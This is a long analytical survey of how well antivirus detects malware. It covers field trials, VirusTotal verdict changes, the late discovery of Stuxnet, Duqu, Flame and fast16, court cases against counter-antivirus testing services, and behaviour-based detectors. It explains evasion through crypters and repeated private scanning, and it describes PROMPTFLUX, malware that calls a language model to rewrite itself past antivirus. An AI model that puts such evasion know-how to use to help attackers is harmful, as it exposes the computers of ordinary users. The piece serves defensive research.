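After a flaw became public, attacks using it increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. These factors are rough, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and detections afterwards. But if even part of the increase is real, most people who encounter such an exploit do so after vendors have had a chance to write a signature for it.

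### A trial with 50 laptops

*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) studied what happened on computers after an attack got through, which download records can't show. It borrowed its method from medical trials. Fifty volunteers, recruited around the University of Montreal, bought identical laptops at a reduced price and used them as their own for four months. Each laptop ran Trend Micro's antivirus and a set of monitoring tools. Every month the researchers inspected the laptops for anything the antivirus had missed. They paid the volunteers for attending these inspections, enough in total to cover the cost of the laptop.

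The antivirus detected 95 threats on 19 of the laptops, so 38% of the volunteers encountered malware within four months. One laptop accounted for 28 of the detections. At least 17 threats arrived on USB sticks or external drives.

*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque et al., 2018), a later analysis of the same trial, reports 20 missed threats on ten laptops. Twelve were unwanted programs, seven were adware (software that displays advertisements), and one was a fake antivirus product that demanded payment. The tested product's detection rate depends heavily on which of these count as threats.

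| Missed programs that count as threats | Number missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 83% |
| Adware and the fake antivirus | 8 | 92% |
| The fake antivirus only | 1 | 99% |

Two laboratories had scored Trend Micro at 98% and 99% for the same period. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues compared these scores with the first two rows and concluded that antivirus works less well in real life. The third row, which they did not calculate, matches the laboratory scores. The gap may therefore come mostly from browser toolbars and similar programs, which people install without noticing and which vendors don't always treat as malware. Months later, the researchers rescanned the 19 files they had captured, and Trend Micro's scanner still detected none of them. The company may have judged these programs acceptable, or it may never have received them.

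The trial was too small to show how often serious malware gets through. The researchers learned of the fake antivirus only because its constant warnings led the laptop's owner to call them. Malware that hid itself could also have escaped the monthly inspections, which relied largely on looking programs up in online databases. Owners did not reliably notice missed threats either, reporting nothing strange in 7 of 15 questionnaires about them.

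A much larger study by the security company SurfRight in 2009 had gloomier results. Among 107,435 users, its scanner found infections on 32% of computers with up-to-date antivirus and 46% of those without protection. But Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues point out that people often run a second scanner because they already suspect an infection. Both figures are therefore probably too high for computers in general.

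### Files that exist on only one computer

Antivirus vendors are most likely to miss files that exist on very few computers. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues studied program files on 100 million computers whose owners shared data with Norton, Symantec's consumer brand. About 89% of the files reported in 2015 existed on only one computer. Among files known to be malicious, that share rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015, so a hash signature for most of them would protect no other computer.

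Many of these files are variants of known malware, though. Li and colleagues examined 800 malware families and found that 31%, or about 250, appeared only in files that were each found on a single computer. These families produced more than 80% of all such malicious files. A good family signature could cover thousands of them. Another 60% of families appeared only in files that were each found on several computers. There were fewer of these files, but they caused many of the detections.

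Rarity is a poor warning sign by itself, because for every malicious file found on only one computer, there were 80 harmless ones. Microsoft's .NET software, for example, compiles programs on the user's own machine, which usually produces a file that exists nowhere else. Li and colleagues built a classifier that caught 92% of the malicious single-computer files with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. At a ratio of 80 to 1, only about 45% of its alarms would be correct, so the researchers remove the obviously harmless files before running the classifier.

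Many files never get a reliable label. Trend Micro followed software downloads for seven months, and more than 83% of the files still could not be classified as harmless or malicious two years after they first appeared. More than 69% of the computers had downloaded at least one such file. Most of the unclassified files are probably harmless, judging by the ratio of 80 to 1. Published detection rates generally leave them out because no one can tell whether a scanner judged them correctly.

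### How verdicts change on VirusTotal

Researchers often label files by checking how many engines on VirusTotal flag them. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, tested how stable these verdicts are. They had 65 engines scan 14,423 Windows programs every day for more than a year. VirusTotal had first received all of these programs on 31 August 2018.

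The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times, or about 2.7 times per engine and file. About 68% of the changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Two-thirds of the changes coincided with an update to the engine. Another 15% occurred when neither the engine's version nor its update date had changed, and the researchers had no good explanation for these.

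About half of the files had no alarms on the first day, and at least one engine later flagged 81% of those. Most of these later alarms were probably isolated mistakes, because 6,975 of the 14,423 files never had two engines flag them on the same day. Only 3% of the files ever changed status if two engines must agree before a file counts as malware, compared with 42% if one engine is enough. Of 93 research papers that explained how they used VirusTotal's labels, 50 relied on a single engine's alarm.

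Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, looked for late detection among 210 million files new to VirusTotal in 2021. They found that 0.3% passed every engine at first but were later flagged by at least four. The median delay was 7 days and the mean was 24 days. The 0.3% rate is far below the miss rates in laboratory tests because a file had to escape as many as 70 engines, while most customers have only one. It is also a minimum, because the researchers saw only one scan for 82% of the files and could not have noticed a later change. PDF documents made up 11% of the files that escaped at first but only 5% of all files.

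These delays start when VirusTotal receives a file. Among new malicious files that appeared both there and in a large security vendor's customer data, the median file reached VirusTotal 4.4 hours after it reached a customer's computer, but 12% took at least three months. Of the malicious files that the vendor detected and the researchers did not see on VirusTotal that year, about 89% had never been submitted.

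Zhu and colleagues also compared 36 vendors' desktop scanners with the same vendors' VirusTotal engines, using 120 disguised copies of ransomware and 236 harmless programs. Twenty-five vendors' engines caught more of the malware on VirusTotal than their desktop scanners did, while 26 vendors had better precision on the desktop. VirusTotal may therefore overstate how much disguised malware a desktop scanner detects, though a complete product could still stop the ransomware when it runs. The desktop scanners had no internet connection in the main comparison, and connecting them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

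### Common attacks and costly ones

The most common malware on VirusTotal differs from what most people encounter. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal malware with data from tens of millions of Windows computers. The largest family on VirusTotal, Berbew, had 19.4 million distinct files but appeared on fewer than 2,000 of the computers. The ten families that reached the most computers were all unwanted programs, and the most common was on 2 million computers.

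The very high scores in recent laboratory tests are plausible for these everyday threats, since the Montreal trial found only one clearly malicious program that got past the antivirus. But a score of 99% is almost no evidence that antivirus would catch an attack on three computers that nobody discovers for eight months. Such an attack would barely affect the score even if the test included it.

None of these studies measured financial losses, so they can't show how much of the total harm comes from rare attacks, but the price of attack tools is a clue. In 2012 a zero-day vulnerability sold for between $5,000 and $250,000, and an attacker who uses one on a handful of computers presumably expects to gain more than the purchase price. Suppose an antivirus product stops 999 attacks that would each have cost $100 and misses one that costs $1 million. It would stop 99.9% of the attacks but prevent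 only about 9% of the damage.

### Whether AI has changed the supply of new malware

All these measurements date from before language models could write much malware. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes some of the first malicious programs that call a language model while they run. PROMPTFLUX was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus would not recognise it. It was still in development and could not yet break into a computer. PROMPTSTEAL used an openly available model to generate commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer. Google reported that Russian military hackers had used it against Ukraine.

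Mutation engines were already rewriting code in the 1990s to change its appearance and evade signatures, and by late 2021 VirusTotal was receiving about a million new files a day. Calling an outside model to do this has disadvantages for the attacker. The program needs a connection to the model, which the provider may be able to cut off, and it has to carry or fetch the instructions it sends the model, which gives defenders something else to look for.

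AI could matter more by reducing the work an attack takes. Attackers could, for example, combine automated tools with cheap open models to prepare more attacks with the same number of people. If tailoring malware to a single company becomes easy, attacks that reach only a few computers may become much more common, even if they use familiar techniques. Researchers using download records would be slow to notice such a change, because they can identify an attack in the records only after somebody has discovered the malware.

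## State malware that antivirus missed for years: Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame

Analysts have reconstructed a few long-hidden attacks in more detail than download records allow. The best known are Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, which came to light between 2010 and 2012. Stuxnet's makers designed it to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, while Duqu and Flame stole information. Governments probably made all three. GBH's *Flame virus fuels political heat over cyber threats* (2012) cites a New York Times report that presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both authorised computer attacks on Iran, culminating in Stuxnet.

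### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a customer in Iran asked VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, for help with computers that kept crashing and restarting. Sergey Ulasen, who investigated, described the case to Eugene Kaspersky in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011). Ulasen first suspected a Windows misconfiguration or a conflict between programs, but he concluded that malware was to blame because many other computers on the customer's network had the same problem, even some with a fresh copy of Windows. The company's usual methods couldn't detect the malware, and finding it on an infected machine took a lot of effort.

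Luck played a part in the discovery. Stuxnet was expertly made apart from the crashes, and without them the customer might never have asked for help. The person who reported the problem was a friend of Ulasen's and contacted him directly when technical support couldn't solve it. VirusBlokAda then tried to alert Microsoft but got no proper response, so Ulasen published the details on VirusBlokAda's website and a public forum.

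Each copy of Stuxnet contains a dated list of the computers it has passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* uses these lists to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The first infection happened on 23 June 2009, about 12 hours after the makers compiled the program. Stuxnet had been spreading for just under a year when VirusBlokAda reported it on 17 June 2010. Symantec began detecting it by name on 13 July. Its scanner had previously detected Stuxnet under the generic label "Trojan Horse", but the dossier gives no start date for this, which may have been after VirusBlokAda's report.

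An older version of Stuxnet went unnoticed for much longer. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that someone submitted a copy to a public malware scanning service on 15 November 2007. Nobody recognised it for more than five years. The attackers had registered its control servers in November 2005.

Antivirus companies took less time to recognise the versions of Stuxnet that spread more aggressively. Version 0.5 spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. The June 2009 version could also spread across office networks and on USB sticks. The March 2010 version added a new way of infecting computers from USB sticks and caused 69% of the infections that Symantec could trace. VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet 12 weeks after that version's first known infection. This is weak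 evidence that quiet malware goes undetected for longer, because it comes from one family and Symantec recovered few copies of the 2009 version, which may have spread further than was recorded.

### Duqu

Duqu's discovery depended on one person's memory of Stuxnet. *Son of Stuxnet* (Zetter, 2014) begins the story on 1 September 2011 with Boldizsár Bencsáth, who taught computer science at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. He was soon investigating an attack that looked like a state's work, and he spent a weekend rereading the technical literature on Stuxnet. According to The Intercept (2014), which published Zetter's article, Duqu and Stuxnet had nearly identical encryption routines and shared a decryption key.

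A signature can match a shared key. Antivirus companies had been studying Stuxnet for more than a year by then, so a good family signature might have caught Duqu if the scanner could reach the key inside the file.

Bencsáth's group, CrySyS Lab, also found how Duqu infected computers. His *Abusing Duqu, Flame, MiniFlame* describes a Word document that exploited an undisclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. Microsoft issued a first patch in December 2011 and more in May 2012.

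It isn't clear how long Duqu had been active before Bencsáth's investigation. Security Affairs' *Wiper, assumptions and difficulties analyzing a malware* dates one Duqu file to 3 November 2010, ten months before it. Mikko Hypponen, chief research officer of the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, put the gap at over a year.

### Flame

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to find a program that was deleting data across the Middle East. According to Kaspersky's *The Flame*, its experts were looking for that program, which they called Wiper, when they found Flame, a much larger program that recorded conversations, keystrokes and screenshots. Kaspersky, CrySyS Lab and Iran's computer emergency response team all announced the discovery at the end of May 2012.

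Antivirus companies then searched their archives. Hypponen wrote in a column on F-Secure's website that the company had held samples of Flame from 2010 and 2011 without knowing it. The samples had arrived through automated reporting, and the system had never flagged them for an analyst to examine.

AT&T Cybersecurity's *How old is Flame* traced Flame-related files on VirusTotal back to May 2009 and an early version of the main module to July 2009. Five vendors' antivirus engines flagged the May 2009 file with generic signatures when it arrived. Three flagged another component that December, and only Microsoft's flagged a third in July 2010. MIT Technology Review was therefore slightly wrong to write that no security software had raised the alarm in at least two years, although nobody recognised the flagged files as parts of a large spying operation. Zhu and colleagues found that isolated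 alarms on VirusTotal are often mistakes, which may be why these attracted so little attention.

The often-repeated claim that Flame was circulating by 2007 has weaker support. CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012) reports that users of the security company Webroot encountered a file called WAVESUP3.DRV in Europe on 5 December 2007. Flame's main module copies itself to a file of that name, but the name alone doesn't prove that the 2007 file was Flame. Kaspersky first thought that Flame's makers had created most of it no earlier than 2010. It later moved the start of development to about 2008, and its *New investigation points to three new Flame-related malicious programs* dates the underlying platform to 2006. The uploads to VirusTotal show that antivirus missed Flame for three years, and it may have done so for five or more.

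### Why the samples passed

Several explanations have been popular, and each fits some of these programs better than others.

One reason antivirus missed the malware is that it carried a valid digital signature, which made it look trustworthy. Software companies sign their programs with digital certificates so that Windows can check who issued them. (These signatures are unrelated to the ones in a scanner's database.) Stuxnet's drivers, the components that run deepest in Windows, were signed with genuine certificates stolen from the hardware companies Realtek and JMicron. Kushner writes in *The Lessons of Stuxnet* that antivirus companies' automated detection programs couldn't handle this. Stolen certificates are also a problem for allowlists that approve everything a company has signed.

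The unsigned version of Stuxnet had gone unnoticed for seven months when the attackers first signed one of its drivers, on 25 January 2010. CrySyS Lab found no valid signature on Flame's drivers either. *The threat from Flamer* (2012), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that Flame's makers instead exploited a known weakness in an old cryptographic algorithm to make Flame look like a legitimate Windows update.

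Hypponen also thought the programs passed because they lacked the disguises that scanners look for, such as custom packers. Flame instead contained widely used libraries for databases, encryption and scripting, which made it look more like a business database system than malware. With all its modules it took up about 20 megabytes, and Kaspersky argued that its size was "precisely why" nobody had found it, since most malware is small. Size can't explain all three cases, because Stuxnet was only about a twentieth as large. The makers did use some packing, though. CrySyS Lab's comparison lists UPX, a common packer, for Stuxnet, Duqu and some of Flame's files.

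Undisclosed flaws helped the attackers get in, but such flaws don't hide the malware installed through them. Stuxnet exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. Two of them were not entirely secret. A security magazine had published details of one in April 2009, 17 months before Microsoft patched it, and an unrelated trojan had used another in November 2008 without anyone noticing.

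Hypponen believed that the attackers had tested their malware against all the relevant antivirus products before releasing it. He inferred this ("as far as we can tell"), but the programs show that their makers had studied particular products. Stuxnet 0.5 left out some of its modules if it found certain security software. Cluley notes in *Flame malware* that Flame stored its code in a different type of file when McAfee's scanner was running.

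The last explanation is that few people ever encountered the malware. Kaspersky believed that Duqu had fewer than 50 targets. Flame had more, but its operators seemed to keep the number of infected computers roughly constant. They would infect several dozen, look through the data they collected, remove Flame from the uninteresting machines and start again. These removals left fewer copies for anyone to find.

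### Whether the attackers were simply too good

In a June 2012 column, Hypponen called Flame "a failure for the antivirus industry" and said the industry should have done better. He also argued that the contest was unfair, because governments have large budgets and unlimited time and can buy the products they need to evade, while antivirus companies have to avoid false alarms. He recommended that likely targets add other defences, such as allowlisting and network traffic monitoring.

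There are two versions of the column. The one on F-Secure's site says that consumer antivirus products "can't protect well" against malware from well-funded states. The one that the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted leaves out "well" and calls Flame a "spectacular failure". The milder claim is easier to defend because nobody knows how often antivirus has stopped a state's malware.

In *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware*, Schneier doubted that Flame's evasion methods were much better than those of criminals, who also test their malware against commercial antivirus products. F-Secure and other companies already had samples of Flame but had done nothing with them. Schneier thought military malware differed mainly in spreading slowly and quietly, so analysts never made it a priority.

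F-Secure replied in *Commoditization vs. Specialization* (Sean, 2012) that most criminal malware is also quiet, at least compared with a worm like Conficker, and that Flame had not really spread at all, because its operators used it in targeted attacks. Schneier found this reply insubstantial. The second point arguably supports his view that Flame escaped attention because it reached so few computers.

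Kurt Wismer, commenting on Schneier's post, distinguished evading a scanner from evading its vendor. Evading the scanner is easy, but the vendor usually receives a copy soon afterwards and responds. Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame were unusual because the vendors' own sorting systems didn't flag them as probable malware. Wismer thought this was because they looked so unlike ordinary malware, with features such as Flame's professional database software.

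F-Secure's archive is better evidence for Schneier's and Wismer's explanations than for Hypponen's. The company had received Flame but hadn't looked at it, and better evasion of the scanner wouldn't explain that. Schneier's and Wismer's explanations are compatible, since an analyst has little reason to open a file that looks like business software and that hardly anyone has reported. Hypponen's point about false alarms also applies to sorting files for analysts, because a system sensitive enough to pick out Flame would have sent them many harmless files too.

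Another commenter suggested that US law had kept Symantec and McAfee from selling to Iran. If so, two of the largest vendors had few customers in the country where they were most likely to find a sample.

### Two later discoveries

In June 2012, Kaspersky's analysts found a new platform, Gauss, by looking for programs that shared Flame's distinguishing features, as Kaspersky's *Gauss* describes. Securelist's *Gauss* (2012) says the platform began operating around September 2011, about nine months before the analysts found it. As with Duqu, they used a known program to find an unknown one, which works only if the two share code or design.

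The other case is fast16, which was built in 2005 but not publicly identified until April 2026. Flame and several other advanced spying tools contain an interpreter for Lua, a small scripting language, so researchers at the security company SentinelOne searched old malware collections for the earliest Windows malware built this way (*fast16*, 2026). They found svcmgmt.exe, which looked like an ordinary Windows service, and a line of text inside it led them to a second file, fast16.sys. The name "fast16" also appears in a leaked list that operators at the US National Security Agency used to avoid interfering with friendly hacking operations, where its entry reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers the malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American.

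Fast16 makes certain engineering programs produce wrong results. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms that it targeted simulations of high explosives, and that most of the tampering starts only when the simulated material reaches a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches this density only when compressed in an implosion bomb. On almost any computer not used for such simulations, the sabotage would never begin, so watching the program run would not have exposed its purpose. Watching could have revealed that it copied itself to other machines, but it was designed to stay within the local network and did not install itself if it found any of 18 security products.

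Somebody uploaded svcmgmt.exe to VirusTotal nearly a decade before SentinelOne's report. When the report came out, one engine flagged the file, with limited confidence. In July 2026 SentinelOne's researchers used their investigation to test whether AI models could do the whole analysis unaided. If models can do this cheaply, vendors could re-examine old files that no analyst has had time to study.

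### Whether the gap has narrowed

The table lists the six programs in the order of their earliest reasonably firm dates.

| Malware | Earliest date | Recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | 2005 (compiled) | April 2026 | about 20 years |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2007 (copy submitted) | 2013 | over 5 years |
| Flame | May 2009 (copy submitted) | May 2012 | 3 years |
| Stuxnet, later versions | June 2009 (first infection) | June 2010 | 1 year |
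| Duqu | November 2010 (file date) | September 2011 | 10 months |
| Gauss | September 2011 (first use) | June 2012 | 9 months |

The steadily shorter gaps are weak evidence of progress, because the table includes only malware that has been found. All the programs except fast16 were found by 2013, so one that appeared in September 2011 could not have a three-year gap. Programs from 2011 that are still hidden would have much longer gaps, but they are missing from the table. A table made in 2013 would have left out fast16 and its 20-year gap. For the same reason, nobody can yet know how many attacks launched in 2025 will stay hidden for a decade.

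These cases show that malware can escape every major antivirus product for years, even when vendors or scanning services hold copies. A miss rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many such programs governments have released. The cases are also famous because antivirus missed them. If a scanner blocks a state's malware on the first day under a generic name, the vendor may never learn who made it, and nobody writes its history. Relying on the famous cases therefore makes antivirus look worse against state malware than it may be.

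A second bias works in the other direction, because the record omits the best-hidden programs. The mean of 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras found for attacks on undisclosed flaws has the same limitation. McDonald and colleagues know of other versions of Stuxnet that nobody has recovered. The number of victims is also uncertain when malware erases its traces. ENISA cited estimates of between 100 and 1,000 computers infected with Flame, but Kaspersky later found a single control server that had received data from more than 5,000. G DATA's *Flame / Flamer /Skywiper* (2012) concluded that nobody will ever know the total, because Flame erases itself so efficiently. Wiper, the program Kaspersky was originally looking for, destroyed so much of each disk that nothing remained to trace the attack. Kaspersky still had no copy of it when it announced Flame.

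## Court records on services that test malware against antivirus

Hypponen could only infer that governments had tested Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame against antivirus products before releasing them. There is direct evidence that ordinary criminals test their malware this way. Police have closed several businesses that sold such tests, and courts have convicted the people behind two of them.

### How the trade works

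Someone who wants to get known malware past antivirus can buy a crypter to change the file's appearance. A counter-antivirus service then scans the new file with many antivirus products and reports which ones flag it. If too many do, the customer or the crypter's seller makes another altered version and scans it, repeating the process until few or no products flag the file.

The prices are low. Scan4You, for years the largest known service, charged 15 cents for one scan or $30 a month for 100,000, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Man Running 'Product Testing' Service for Malware Made Thousands* reports that one British seller asked $7.99 a month for a basic crypter and $90 for a lifetime licence to a better one.

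VirusTotal offers similar scans for free. Symantec's *Scan4You Masterminds Found Guilty by U.S. Court* summarises what its employee Vikram Thakur told the jury in the Scan4You trial, which was that a legitimate service makes its results available to every vendor that subscribes, while an underground one gives them only to the person who submitted the file. An attacker who tests on VirusTotal therefore gives vendors a sample before the attack begins, though they may not examine it, as happened with Flame.

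### Scan4You

Ruslans Bondars and a childhood friend, Jurijs Martisevs, ran Scan4You from at least 2009 until it went offline in May 2017, shortly after their arrests. Bondars managed the technical side, and Martisevs handled advertising and customer support. Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018. Two months later, a federal jury in Virginia convicted Bondars on two conspiracy charges and one charge of aiding and abetting computer intrusions. The judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*.

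Martisevs agreed in a statement of facts that Scan4You had thousands of users and scanned millions of malicious files. The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S.* quotes the statement and adds that Scan4You checked each file against 30 security scanners. Symantec says the service had at least 30,000 customers.

Prosecutors described two of these customers. One tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from US shops and cost a single retailer about $292 million. The other developed Citadel, a program that infected over 11 million computers to steal from bank accounts and caused more than $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer built Scan4You into the Citadel toolkit so that buyers could test their copies without visiting its website.

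For sentencing, the court found a total loss of $20.5 billion. The two examples account for less than 4% of that, and the Justice Department didn't explain the rest in its announcement, so the figure is an unreliable measure of the damage the testing caused.

Bondars appealed, arguing that Scan4You was a legitimate service and that he knew nothing of any particular customer's plans. The appeal court rejected this. Diaz (2020), in *United States of America v. Ruslans Bondars*, compared Bondars to a man who had supplied blank plastic cards to credit card counterfeiters and must have known what they were for. Bondars and Martisevs had advertised on hacking forums, run ads for malware on their own site and used the service to develop malware themselves. When police in the United Kingdom arrested one of their partners, the two men discussed whether to scale back, but didn't.

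### reFUD.me and AVCheck

The British case involved a smaller operator, Goncalo Esteves, a computing student from Colchester. He sold crypters called Cryptex Lite and Cryptex Reborn and ran reFUD.me, a site where customers could test the results. ("FUD" stands for "fully undetectable".) Police arrested him in November 2015. In January 2018 he admitted two computer misuse offences and one count of money laundering (National Crime Agency, *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers*), and a London court jailed him for two years the following month. The computer misuse charges were for making or supplying tools for other people's offences (Enterprise Times, 2018).

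The size of this business is uncertain. reFUD.me claimed 1.2 million scans. SecurityWeek's *Briton Pleads Guilty to Running Malware Services* dates the site to February 2015, which would mean roughly 4,000 scans a day, but The Register's *Essex black hat behind Cryptex and reFUD gets two years behind bars* (2018) has it running from October 2011, which would mean about 800. The Register also reports estimated Bitcoin earnings of half a million pounds, while Vice's *The Hacker Training Ground in Suburban Essex* reports that police told the court the site's operator had laundered just over £11,000. reFUD.me used Scan4You's scanners through the same kind of connection as Citadel, so the two services' totals may include some of the same scans.

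AVCheck was one of the largest services still operating in 2025. On 27 May that year, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized its domain and those of three related crypting sites, including Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru. Investigators had first made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were selling, according to the US Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* quotes court filings in which the FBI alleges that the criminals behind the Ryuk ransomware used Cryptor.biz and that the site had come up in at least 37 other investigations across 29 FBI field offices. These filings are applications for seizure warrants, so they contain only the government's side.

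Dutch military police arrested a 33-year-old man on suspicion of running AVCheck when he returned from the United Arab Emirates to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in January 2026. Data from the seized servers led investigators to him and to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped him, according to Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network*. The authorities were withholding his name until a court decided whether he was guilty.

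### Whether the testing worked

These records leave little doubt that serious criminals tested their malware before using it, but they provide much less evidence about whether the tests helped. To convict Bondars of aiding computer intrusions, the jury had to find that he did something to further them and that he meant to. It didn't have to find that any victim's antivirus would have stopped the malware without the testing.

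The thieves who attacked the retailer submitted versions of their card-stealing program to Scan4You four times in two weeks, then deployed it on the weekend after Thanksgiving in 2013. The Daily Beast gives the number of submissions but not the results, so the last version may have evaded all 30 scanners or only the one the thieves cared about. The court papers don't name the retailer, but the date and description fit Target. If it was Target, the company's new detection tool raised an alarm about the malware despite the testing, but staff failed to act on it.

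Citadel's 11 million infections are also hard to interpret. Some of those computers may have had no antivirus or an outdated one, and prosecutors had strong reason to choose customers who went on to do great damage over those whose carefully tested malware failed on the first day.

People kept paying for testing, which is probably the best evidence that it was useful. Trend Micro estimates that Scan4You could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, which at those prices means many scans. But customers may have valued the service for telling them when scanners had begun to catch an old copy and they needed to replace it, which would be useful even if some products also caught new copies.

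### What repeated testing does to a detection rate

Testing could matter so much because it lets a seller keep making copies until one escapes detection. Suppose a crypter produces copies at random, and one in ten escapes a given set of scanners. A seller who tests each copy privately and discards any that a scanner flags will need ten tries on average to find one that escapes. In general, if p is the chance that a copy escapes, the average number of tries is 1/p, and the chance of finding at least one such copy in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. In this example, that chance is 65% after ten tries and 99% after 44.

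Suppose a laboratory uses the same crypter to make a thousand copies and scans them all with the same products. It will report a detection rate of about 90%. The seller releases only a copy that has already escaped detection by those products, so the detection rate for victims on release day is 0%. Both rates are correct. They differ because the laboratory's average includes copies that the seller would not release.

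Better scanners do little to change this. At a detection rate of 99.99%, the seller would need 10,000 tries on average, and Scan4You sold ten times that many for $30 a month. In Christodorescu and Jha's experiments on disguised malware, the lowest miss rate among the short signatures was 5%. Even at that rate, an attacker with private access to the scanner would need only 20 tries on average. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who can query an AI system repeatedly.

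The result of 0% depends on several assumptions, and a defender can attack each of them:

- **The tests are private.** On a public scanner, the vendors would receive the nine rejected copies and also the tenth, the one that escaped, before any victim did.
- **Tests are cheap and unlimited.** A seller who could afford only three would find an escaping copy 27% of the time.
- **Every copy has a fresh chance.** If a scanner recognises something that all the crypter's copies share, the seller can go on trying forever without success.
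- **The tested scanner matches the one on the victim's computer.** Suppose the full product also watches what programs do, and this catches 80% of copies however they look. Victims then get 80% protection from a product that scored zero in the seller's test.

The last assumption is the most doubtful in practice, because a service that only scans files can't show how a complete product will respond when the malware runs. Even if all the assumptions hold, the 0% detection rate lasts only until a vendor obtains the released copy and writes a signature for it, and the seller can then make a new version.

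### Defences against private testing

An antivirus vendor can keep part of its detector on its own servers. A counter-antivirus service must then either test offline, which leaves that part out, or connect, which reveals the query to the vendor. Panda did far worse offline than online in the AV-Comparatives test, so malware that Panda missed offline might still have been caught on a customer's computer.

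Scan4You scanned files offline and switched off the reports that Trend Micro's product would normally have sent to the company. But it also let customers check whether vendors had blocked their web addresses, and for Trend Micro those checks had to go through the company's servers. In 2012, while studying a tool for attacking web browsers, Trend Micro noticed that computers in Latvia were looking up the addresses that hosted the tool's attacks minutes before criminals used them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Court Convicts Scan4You Mastermind*. The same computers were checking many other addresses.

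Trend Micro watched these lookups for about five years and passed its findings to the FBI. According to Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, malware authors usually checked a web address just before starting a campaign, so the company could in many cases block the address before they used it. Trend Micro gives no number for these cases. The method exposed web addresses but not the malicious files, and it would fail against a service that stopped offering such checks.

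Vendors could also give different customers different versions of the detector. If a copy has a one-in-ten chance of escaping each version, and the versions' mistakes are unrelated, then a copy chosen to escape one version still has a 90% chance of being caught by each of the others. A seller who obtains four versions would need 10,000 tries on average to find a copy that escapes all four, which is affordable at Scan4You's prices, so the defence works only if the seller can't get most of the versions. In practice, the versions would also miss some of the same copies, as the ten engines in the CloudAV study did. The vendor would also have to check every version for false alarms before releasing it.

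Police can also close the services. After Scan4You disappeared, Trend Micro expected the service's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, which it considered the only major competitor left. But it saw no significant growth in the number of web addresses VirusCheckMate checked, and concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had stopped using public services of this kind.

The evidence for such a large effect is thin. Trend Micro counted checks of web addresses, so it would have missed customers who scanned only files. Such counts also vary widely for no obvious reason. Scan4You's fell by almost 90% between October 2013 and June 2016, then recovered completely. Customers may also have moved to another service. According to The Record, AVCheck and its sister sites had served criminals for more than a decade by 2025. If so, AVCheck was probably already open in 2017, but Trend Micro's comparison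 leaves it out.

The announcements of the AVCheck seizure contain no measurements of this sort. The Dutch police tried to discourage customers directly with a fake login page that warned anyone who tried to sign in. They also say the investigation produced key evidence about both users and administrators (Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*). Beginners are the most likely to be deterred, because they need a ready-made service. Trend Micro thinks some counter-antivirus services began as the internal tools of criminal groups, and a group that can build its own loses little when a public one closes.

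## Tests of detectors that watch behaviour or learn from examples

Private testing works best against a scanner that checks what a file looks like. A detector that watches what programs do should be harder to evade.

A detector that watches behaviour records what a running program asks the operating system to do, such as opening files, changing settings, starting other programs or sending data over the network. It checks this record, called a trace, using either rules that an analyst wrote or a model trained on earlier traces. If the trace looks malicious, the detector stops the program or alerts someone.

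Behaviour monitoring is usually the last check on customers' computers. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, describe a typical product that first uses blocklists and signatures, then learned models that examine the file without running it. Behaviour monitoring handles the files that are still undecided, and by then any malware among them is already running.

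### Learning what is normal

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues wanted a detector that needed no examples of attacks (*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, 1996). They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. Their detector learned the normal behaviour of sendmail, a mail delivery program with full control of the computer, and treated any other behaviour as foreign.

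The detector records which system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, follow which others within a short distance. Suppose a normal run consists of the calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap and close, and the detector looks three calls ahead. From the first four calls, it learns that "open" can have "read" one place after it and "mmap" two or three places after it. It then moves along the run one call at a time, adding the pairs it finds.

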